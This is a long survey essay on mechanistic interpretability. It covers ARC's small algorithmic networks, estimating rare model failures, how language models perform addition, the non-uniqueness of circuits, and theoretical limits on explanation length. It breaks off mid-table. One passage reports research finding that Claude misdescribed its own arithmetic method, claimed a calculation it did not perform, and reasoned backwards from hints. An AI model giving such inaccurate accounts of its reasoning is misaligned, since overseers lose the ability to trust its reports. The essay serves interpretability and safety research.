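The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, looks for estimates instead of guarantees. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) on which people can test their methods. ARC regards an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance. Such an estimate is a number, such as the network's accuracy, deduced from its structure and not from a sample of its outputs. A crude example is to guess 10% accuracy for a network that chooses between ten answers, before looking at any weights.

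The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent and read one number at a time. The smallest has ten weights and two hidden units, and takes two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. In the notation below, p and q are the hidden units, and both start at 0:

```
for each number x:
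    new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)
    new q = ReLU( p − q − x)
score for position 0 = p − q
score for position 1 = q − p
```

For the input 3, 5, the units have values (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. Position 0 scores 2 and position 1 scores −2, so the network correctly returns position 0. In general, the score for position 0 is the second number minus the first, which is positive exactly when the first is smaller.

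The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights aren't exactly 1 and −1. ARC worked out the difference D between its scores for position 1 and position 0. If we plot the first number, x₀, against the second, x₁, rays from the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge:

```
D = a₀·x₀ − a₁·x₁        where a₀ and a₁ are positive
```

The network is right if D is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. In four of the wedges, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network never makes a mistake. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁. D should change sign exactly on that line, which requires a₀ = a₁. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048. If a₀ is larger, the network gets a pair of positive numbers wrong whenever the second exceeds the first by less than that proportion, as with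 1.0000 and 1.0002.

This also gives the error rate. ARC draws the inputs from a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the combined angle of the two wedges between the true line and the network's boundary, divided by a full turn. Each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide and a full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of random inputs, but the deduction takes only a handful of operations.

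### When an explanation counts as complete

A correct estimate could still depend on coincidences that it doesn't explain. ARC's test for this is surprise accounting, which adds up how surprising the facts used in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains once we have the explanation. The unit is the bit, and a check that would succeed half the time by chance costs one bit. For the ten-parameter network, the count is:

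| Step | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Check the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 bits |
| Check that a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2^11 in the other two | 22 bits |
| Accuracy, given all this | about 0 bits |

The total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly qualifies, since making a₀ and a₁ nearly equal probably took a lot of optimisation. The same wedge-by-wedge check would fail for a much deeper network, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth and the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

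ARC's other standard compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any compute budget, some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, has a mean squared error no higher than sampling's. Sampling is hard to beat because a thousand random inputs are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.7 percentage points, however complicated the network is.

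The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's pieces to avoid checking them one by one, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was for the smaller one.

### Where the analysis of 432 parameters stops

ARC's methods fail on a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, which takes ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Part of it is easy to read. Units 2 and 4 follow a simple rule, at least approximately:

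```
for each number x:
    new unit 2 = unit 2 + unit 4
    new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)
```

For the inputs 3, 8, 5 and 9, unit 2 goes through 0, 3, 8 and 8, and unit 4 through 3, 5, 0 and 1. Unit 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or 0 if none of them is positive. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Three more units use these two to find the largest number when one of the recent inputs is left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is 99% accurate.

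But that accounts for only 5 of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to units in the hand-built network. It also didn't track the errors in its approximations, which grow as the units get more complicated. So it had no good way to estimate the accuracy from what it understood, and it offered this as a challenge to other researchers.

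Readers of the post made some progress. Keane found that the network is 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero, so its errors depend on numbers that are irrelevant to the task. He also described how some units compare the inputs, but said his understanding was incomplete. Another reader found that the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and the time since the largest appeared, predict the activity of four units very closely. Most of these findings come from observing the running network, while the challenge requires a deduction from its weights. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, later called the progress on these networks "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to being met.

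Researchers have made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained ReLU networks by calculating how a distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, instead of running individual inputs through the network. They tracked each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together, and further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. With four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

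ARC then launched a contest for better methods on such networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and closed on 17 October 2026. Success in the contest would support the matching sampling principle, but it wouldn't solve the 432-parameter network, because training gave that network's weights structure. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimate for a trained network will also need information about how training selected the weights.

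### The intended, tidy and actual functions

When we say that we know what a network computes, we may mean any of three functions. The intended function is the one the task defines, such as the position of the second-largest number. The tidy function is the one that the algorithm in our explanation computes. The actual function is the one that the trained network computes, errors included. ARC's hand-built networks are tidy versions of its trained ones, so we can compare how often each gives the intended answer:

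| Trained network | Numbers in the list | Accuracy when trained | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 parameters | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 parameters | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

All of the intended functions have short explicit descriptions. The function that the ten-parameter network actually computes also has one, consisting of the six wedges and their coefficients. The 432-parameter network is a short program, since its weights would fit on a page or two, but nobody has found a short description of when it is wrong.

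This limits what we can learn about behaviour from a tidy algorithm. If we predict that the 432-parameter network will always give the correct position, we will be right 95.3% of the time without knowing anything about its mechanism. Predictions from the hand-built network may be no more accurate. The two networks must agree on at least 94.3% of inputs, because both are right on at least that many, but their errors could fall on entirely different inputs. To predict behaviour better than the task alone allows, an explanation has to account for the trained network's errors. Yip and colleagues' extra frequencies and ARC's wedges are useful for this reason, although both make the account less tidy.

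### Estimating rare failures

The errors of the ten-parameter network all occur when the two numbers are nearly equal, so an adversary who knew this could produce them at will. For many purposes, though, an explanation that ignores these errors is good enough if it is right 99% of the time.

Errors also matter most in the use ARC wants mechanistic estimates for. A model that does something harmful once in a million inputs will do it about a hundred times a day if it receives a hundred million inputs a day. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the problem of measuring such risks low probability estimation. The goal is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, for inputs from a specified distribution, when the property is too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size. They add that a rare failure can become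 common after deployment if conditions change or someone searches for inputs that cause it.

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that the models rank first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true frequencies by running about four billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. They compared two main approaches:

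- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for having looked in unusual places.
- **Activation extrapolation** runs ordinary inputs and uses the activations to estimate how often the rare token would appear. The better version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 runs into about four billion artificial ones.

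Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But searching for inputs can't work for every model. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can still estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2^256 by treating the function as random. So we can sometimes estimate how often a failure happens without knowing which inputs cause it.

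A more careful version of the view that errors are noise is that we may not need to describe every error if we can describe their statistics. Whether this works depends on how closely the errors resemble the noise we assume. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the two parts of the activations are uncorrelated but not independent, and that recombining them tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs. Importance sampling has the opposite problem, because it often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and estimates their probability as zero.

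Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a hundred million could be the last of eight stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. The method starts from ordinary activations and moves them in stages towards the region that produces the rare token. If overestimates and underestimates count about equally, it was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about equal on the third. If missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm, recombination can be the better choice, because it usually overestimates the probability when it is wrong.

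For random networks, the assumption of noise is much closer to the truth. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always find no examples of such rare events. If such estimates worked on trained networks, developers could train a model to lower its estimated risk of a failure that had never occurred in testing. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of structure learned in training and a random remainder, but they leave how to separate the two to future work.

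## From behaviour to mechanism: simple functions with complicated algorithms

ARC's 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time, but ARC could explain only 5 of its 16 hidden units. A short description of what a network does can therefore be nearly right and still leave most of the steps unknown. Similarly, "it adds the two numbers" describes the outputs of large language models doing addition well, but it is equally true of a calculator or a printed table of sums, so it doesn't explain how the models add.

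### How language models add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B and three other language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important parts, they used activation patching. As in the tests on Leela, they copied one component's activations from a run on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, into a run on the original and measured how far the answer shifted. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where units in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Interpretability researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

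The circuit needed only about 200 units in each of 16 layers, and most of these follow simple rules. One is very active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they raise it enough for the model to choose it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to at least one such rule and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. The matching was fairly loose, since a unit needed only a 60% overlap with a rule, and people had chosen the rules by looking at the units.

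Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a much tidier account of three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent a number a approximately like this, where C is a fitted matrix:

```
helix(a) = C · [ a,
                 cos(2πa/2),    sin(2πa/2),
                 cos(2πa/5),    sin(2πa/5),
                 cos(2πa/10),   sin(2πa/10),
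                 cos(2πa/100),  sin(2πa/100) ]
```

This representation places a number on a line and on four circles, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. The models could then add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For example, to add 36 and 59 on the circle with ten positions, they would start at 6 and move 9 positions forward. That makes 15, which is one full turn plus 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle with 100 positions, they would start at 36 and move 59 positions forward to reach 95.

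To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, replaced its activations for the first number with those for another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The score rose by 8.34 with the full activations, 7.21 with the fitted helix, which has nine components, and 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the same size. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, attention heads bring together the helices for the two numbers, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines two helices into one, which is the central step of the clock algorithm.

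*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. According to the fuller account in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, one path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92, without either path carrying a 1.

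The component that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helps the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

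These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A bag of heuristics is also an algorithm, though a long one, and both accounts can be true because one describes single units and the other describes the pattern those units form together. For example, a unit that is active when the first number is even follows a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, and reads a position on a circle with two positions in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Anthropic's last-digit path would also fit a circle with ten positions. The remaining disagreement is about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several.

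*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, it would first add 10 and 5 to get 15, and then convert 15 to March. Small networks can do modular addition in one step, so correct answers alone would not reveal that Llama uses two. The researchers traced the mechanism to 28 units, but only in this model.

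*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a related task and measures how well several candidate explanations fit a model's answers and its responses to interventions. The paper concludes that these experiments don't single out one algorithm, and that a model may use heuristics and exact calculation together.

### The model's own account

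When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation, and found the same parallel paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, through training on the answers.

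Claude's reply describes a correct method for adding 36 and 59, so checking that the method gives the right answer would not reveal that the reply misdescribes the steps the model took. The conclusion that it misdescribes them needs some caution, because Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The tracing is good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that nothing elsewhere in the model carries a 1.

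A model's written reasoning can be accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that Claude had internally represented the step it wrote down, finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led there. We therefore need other evidence before we accept or reject a model's account of its method.

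### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation leave only one candidate. They used networks small enough to check a huge number of explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Several formulas compute this function, including:

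```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

The first step was to search for circuits by trying every way of removing units and connections, and keeping the circuits that still gave the right answer for every input. The second was to go through each circuit layer by layer, looking for ways to interpret its units as logic gates. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for the input 00, 0.5 for 01 and 10, and 1 for 11. If only 0 counts as "off", the unit computes OR. If 0.5 counts as "off" too, it computes AND. This second search kept every interpretation that was consistent with the units before it.

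In this one network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from two formulas and looking for units that could represent their intermediate results. A match counted only if changing an intermediate result had the same effect in the formula and in the network. Both formulas passed, with 159 matches between them.

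As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The counts are high partly because a circuit with one extra unit counts as a new circuit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer circuit interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But no network had exactly one.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always help, as an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and returns "A or B". Either unit alone is enough to return X, so there are two equally small circuits. The table compares the full model with three possible circuits when X = 1. Setting a unit to 0 has no effect on a circuit that leaves that unit out.

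| | No intervention | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits give the right output, but only the one with both units also responds correctly to the interventions. Testing interventions can therefore rule out explanations that pass tests of output alone.

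Language models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions that take two steps, such as one where a model must identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected units with those from the first step alone, which often made the model prefer "Simba", and then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it. The study was small, and it identified these subsets from the models' scores without checking the text the models would produce.

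Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small networks trained to use two distinct rules, so the tests weren't simply too weak to find one.

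*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits for the same task can exist. A large network has so many combinations of connections that some of them produce nearly the same output, and a small difference doesn't matter if the right answer scores well above the others. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers need to test for interchangeability in each case.

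Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

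The reply works less well when we want to change a model. In the example with A and B, someone who believed the A-only explanation would remove A to stop the model returning 1, but it would still return 1.

### Why finding the right circuit is hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer networks. The table lists some of its results. "Easy" again means solvable in polynomial time, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP.

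| What we want to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A limited number of units whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of units that includes part of every circuit sufficient for the answer | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A circuit that gives the answer, and one unit it can't lose | Easy | Open |

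The last problem is easy because we can remove units one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit we had just before the change gives the right answer and needs the unit we removed next, but it may also contain many units it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why popular search methods, which also remove parts one by one, produce useful circuits that are often larger than necessary and vary with the settings.

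Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the hard problems easy in general if the unproved conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is true.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that circuits are hard to find in the networks we train. Training might produce structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The NP-complete problems may also be manageable in practice, because researchers can translate them into logic problems and use existing solvers. But if P ≠ NP, the results do rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network.

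### Simplified copies and new inputs

We can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs, instead of looking for the mechanism. How well it imitates them depends on where we check. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to separate two classes of points and chose 50 points where it gave both classes roughly equal probability. Around each, he generated random points and fitted a simple surrogate to the network's predictions. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood (a typical error of about 23 percentage points) but 0.1094 close to the chosen point (about 33 percentage points).

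The surrogate was therefore least reliable near the point it was meant to explain. This did not show in the overall average because only about 4% of random points from Burger's distribution fall in the inner region. In another experiment, on census data, over 70% of the points generated by two common methods were physically impossible, with features such as negative working hours. A surrogate fitted to such points partly imitates the model's behaviour on inputs the model will never receive.

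*Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. The surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 on ordinary data but only 0.289 in low-income areas. In high-income areas the score stayed at about 0.65, yet the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did, so fidelity to a network is not the same as accuracy.

A copy that keeps most of the original's mechanism can fail too. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, as in `([]{})`. They then made simplified copies, keeping as few as four dimensions of the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. The four-dimensional copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets,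 but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect.

The simplified copies could also be more accurate than the original model. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A copy that attended only to the highest-scoring bracket did slightly better, so anyone using it to predict the original's behaviour would have missed some of the original's failures. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between copies and originals in models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. They simplified only one component at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

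### What behaviour alone can settle

We can sometimes learn everything about a model's outputs without knowing its mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The recorded answers completely describe what each model outputs on those prompts, including every mistake. "It adds the two numbers" is a much better description of Llama than of GPT-J.

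When there are too many inputs to try them all, a random sample still gives a good estimate of accuracy on inputs of the same kind. A single wrong answer disproves a claim that the model is always right. Neither the estimate nor the disproof requires a theory of how the model works.

Outputs can also give clues about the mechanism. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers in a sum get longer. The formula fitted two language models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The researchers suspected that Gemini Pro was using different algorithms for different lengths. When they told all three models to work through the digits by a specified method, the formula fitted all of them. This supports their suspicion but doesn't identify the algorithms Gemini Pro had been using.

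Even a match on every input would establish only weak equivalence, and it wouldn't tell us what happens if we remove a unit or retrain the model. If we test only some inputs, we can't be sure about the outputs for the rest either. A network could add correctly except for one pair of 20-digit numbers, and it would pass every test that didn't include that pair. If the network used a pseudorandom function to choose its exceptions, studying the ones we had found wouldn't help us predict the next.

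## Judging explanations by length, faithfulness and use

Méloux and colleagues found that more than 45,000 interpretations of a network with just two hidden layers of three units passed the usual tests. Researchers therefore need a way to choose between explanations, and most proposals favour the shortest one that is faithful enough. But "short" can refer to a procedure or to an explicit description, and an explanation that is short in one sense may be enormous in the other.

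### Scoring an explanation by its length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat an explanation as a message that has to convey what a model does. The total cost of the message has two parts:

```
total length = length of the explanation                  (complexity)
             + length of the corrections it still needs   (faithfulness)
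```

A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. Since researchers have the model and can check an explanation against it, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the corrections and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. Nobody can directly measure how long an explanation is for the person who has to understand it, so they use a substitute that a computer can try to minimise:

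```
length = wiring diagram
       + each kind of part, described once
       + how to interpret the parts in human terms
```

Splitting a large part into smaller ones lengthens the description of how the parts connect, but can shorten the explanation as a whole. Suppose a model recognises animals and their colours, and its layers mix the two tasks. If we can rewrite it as two separate mechanisms with the same outputs, each may be much easier to describe than the original layers.

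This score measures the length of a procedure. A chain of 10 tent maps and a chain of 20 use the same part, and their wiring diagrams differ only in the number of copies, so they get almost the same score. Yet the function computed by the longer chain has about a thousand times as many linear pieces.

Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct every part it covers. They argue that correct parts guarantee correct behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstruction is exact, but they allow each part a small error, which can grow. The chain of 20 tent maps returns 0 for an input of 0. If each reconstructed map is off by less than one millionth, the reconstructed chain can return 1, the largest possible error, because each map doubles the error it receives.

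The argument that wiring diagrams will stay manageable relies on a result about functions that a computer can compute efficiently. All such functions split into a moderate number of small parts, each depending on only a few variables. But these functions include one-way functions, if any exist. A one-way function would get a good score, even though a reader with its diagram couldn't feasibly work backwards from an output to an input.

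Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, and so are a poor model of people. They suggest instead using epiplexity, a measure Finzi and colleagues designed for observers with limited time. However, a time limit helps only if it applies to the question we want to answer. A network computes single outputs quickly, so its own program would meet almost any limit on the time per output. To favour explicit descriptions, a score would have to limit the time for answering questions about many inputs at once, such as what the largest output is.

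Seiller's test, which requires an algorithm to be much smaller than the program that implements it, also measures a procedure. We can't apply it to a particular network until we decide how much smaller the algorithm must be, which Seiller leaves open. If the limit were the square root of the program's size, a network of size one billion would need an algorithm of size 32,000 or less. We must also fix the permitted operations in advance. Otherwise a single arrow labelled "do what this network does" would be a tiny algorithm that the network implements. When Seiller links the test to Kolmogorov complexity, he avoids this problem by assuming a fixed procedure for turning the algorithm back into the program. A network that passes can be rebuilt from a short algorithm, but we may still be unable to answer questions about its outputs without running it.

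### Virtues other than length

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that brevity is only one of several explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them.

One virtue is co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each one separately. Suppose a model has refused two related requests. One explanation is that it refuses each independently with probability 1/2. Another is that a single internal feature determines whether it refuses both or neither, each with probability 1/2. Both explanations give each refusal a probability of 1/2. But the first gives the pair a probability of 1/4, while the second gives it 1/2 and so scores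 one bit higher on co-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that predict data unavailable when they were devised, that appeal to general laws, and that are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity. They think explanations of circuits usually do badly on co-explanation and general laws because researchers study each circuit separately.

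Parsimony, conciseness and complexity are three measures of an explanation's simplicity, and they can disagree. Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions, and conciseness measures its length as written. The list of rules for the parity of 100 bits does very badly on both, because its length grows exponentially with the number of bits. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. By that measure the list is very simple, because a few lines of code would print it. Complexity therefore measures a procedure even when the explanation is an explicit description, while parsimony and conciseness measure whichever of the two the researcher has written down.

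The choice of measure affects research. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into simpler features. Researchers usually train them to keep few features active at once, which is a kind of parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that scoring them by description length instead gave a principled way to choose the number of features and stopped them from needlessly splitting one feature into several.

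They consider compact proofs especially promising. In this method, which Gross and colleagues used on networks that find the largest number, simplicity means that a proof about the network's accuracy takes little computation. This measure is closer to what makes a description explicit, but like ARC's surprise accounting, it concerns only one fact about the outputs.

### An inequality for completely faithful explanations

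Some researchers have tried to prove that complete explanations of large models can't be short. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. They compare four quantities:

- x is an input, and y is the output that the environment pairs with it, such as the correct answer to a question.
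- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y.
- |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, at 7 bits each for plain English text.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

They prove that:

```
average of −log2 Q(y|x)  +  average of [ 7|e| + 2 log2(7|e| + 1) ]
                         ≥  average of C(y|x) + c
```

The first term is the model's expected log perplexity, which is low if the model predicts well. The constant c is the same for every model.

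The inequality holds because we can turn the explanation into a program that prints y. The explanation gives the probability of every output, so about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits are enough to identify y. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one, whose length is C(y|x).

For example, suppose C(y|x) averages ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes that no program can compress. If we ignore c and give the explanation the same length for every input, the minimum lengths are:

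| Expected log perplexity | Shortest possible explanation | Pages of 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million bits | 143,000 characters | 71 |
| 5 million bits | 714,000 characters | 357 |
| 1 million bits | 1,286,000 characters | 643 |

The better the model predicts, the longer its complete explanation has to be. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a good model of a complicated environment can't have an explanation that is both complete and short. They recommend giving up completeness and explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application. The inequality also covers a model's internal steps if we count its activations as part of the output.

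Few models produce outputs that long. C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can simply contain y, so we learn almost nothing from the inequality when the output is a single yes-or-no answer. We learn more if we treat many questions as one input. If a model confidently gives the right answers to a million yes-or-no questions, and the answers follow no pattern, the shortest program for the answers has about a million bits, so a complete explanation needs about 143,000 characters. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's argument that a model with a lot of unrelated knowledge has to store it somewhere.

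But a complicated environment doesn't always require a long explanation. Suppose the output records ten million tosses of a fair coin. C(y|x) is then about ten million bits, but so is the log perplexity of the best possible model, which gives every sequence the same probability. "Every sequence is equally likely" explains that model completely. The explanation has to be long only if the outputs are complicated and the model can predict them anyway.

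### How wrong a simpler explanation must be

Rao proves a related result, the complexity gap theorem. If an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation and the model must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also compute the model's function, so the model's shortest program couldn't be longer by more than that constant.

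A complete explanation can be much longer than a simple one that is wrong about only one input. Suppose a program adds correctly except for one randomly chosen pair of 1,000-digit numbers. "It adds" is wrong about only that pair, but a complete explanation must also specify the pair, which takes about 6,600 bits.

Rao also tries to give lower bounds on the error, but some of them are too strong. One implies that, for a typical random yes-or-no function, no explanation noticeably shorter than the full table can match more than three quarters of the outputs. But an explanation that lists the outputs for 60% of the inputs and answers "no" for the rest is about 60% as long as the table and matches about 80% of the outputs.

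Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at once. The complexity gap theorem alone doesn't support this, because one wrong sum is a negligible error by most standards.

### Why these limits concern procedures

Both Rao's theorem and Suzuki and Wang's inequality count any program as an explanation. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation could be easy to understand if it were regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that such an explanation would have a very short equivalent, in this case a loop that prints the string.

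That reply is reasonable for such a simple loop, but other short programs are much less helpful. Suppose we ask a model for the seven-piece chess tablebase. A short program can generate this enormous output, so C(y|x) is small. The inequality therefore allows an explanation about as short as that program, even though the program takes months to run. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the factors their result leaves out.

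The theorems also apply to explicit descriptions, because a description plus a fixed procedure for reading it is a program. But the minimum lengths they give may be far too low. For example, a short procedure can compute the middle bit of a product, but an ordered binary decision diagram for the same function has to be enormous, and we can only show this with a proof about that particular description language.

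### What different uses require

A score is helpful only if it measures the kind of explanation we need, which depends on what we want to use the explanation for. The table compares five uses.

| Use | Complete procedure | Explicit description of the outputs | Partial description |
|---|---|---|---|
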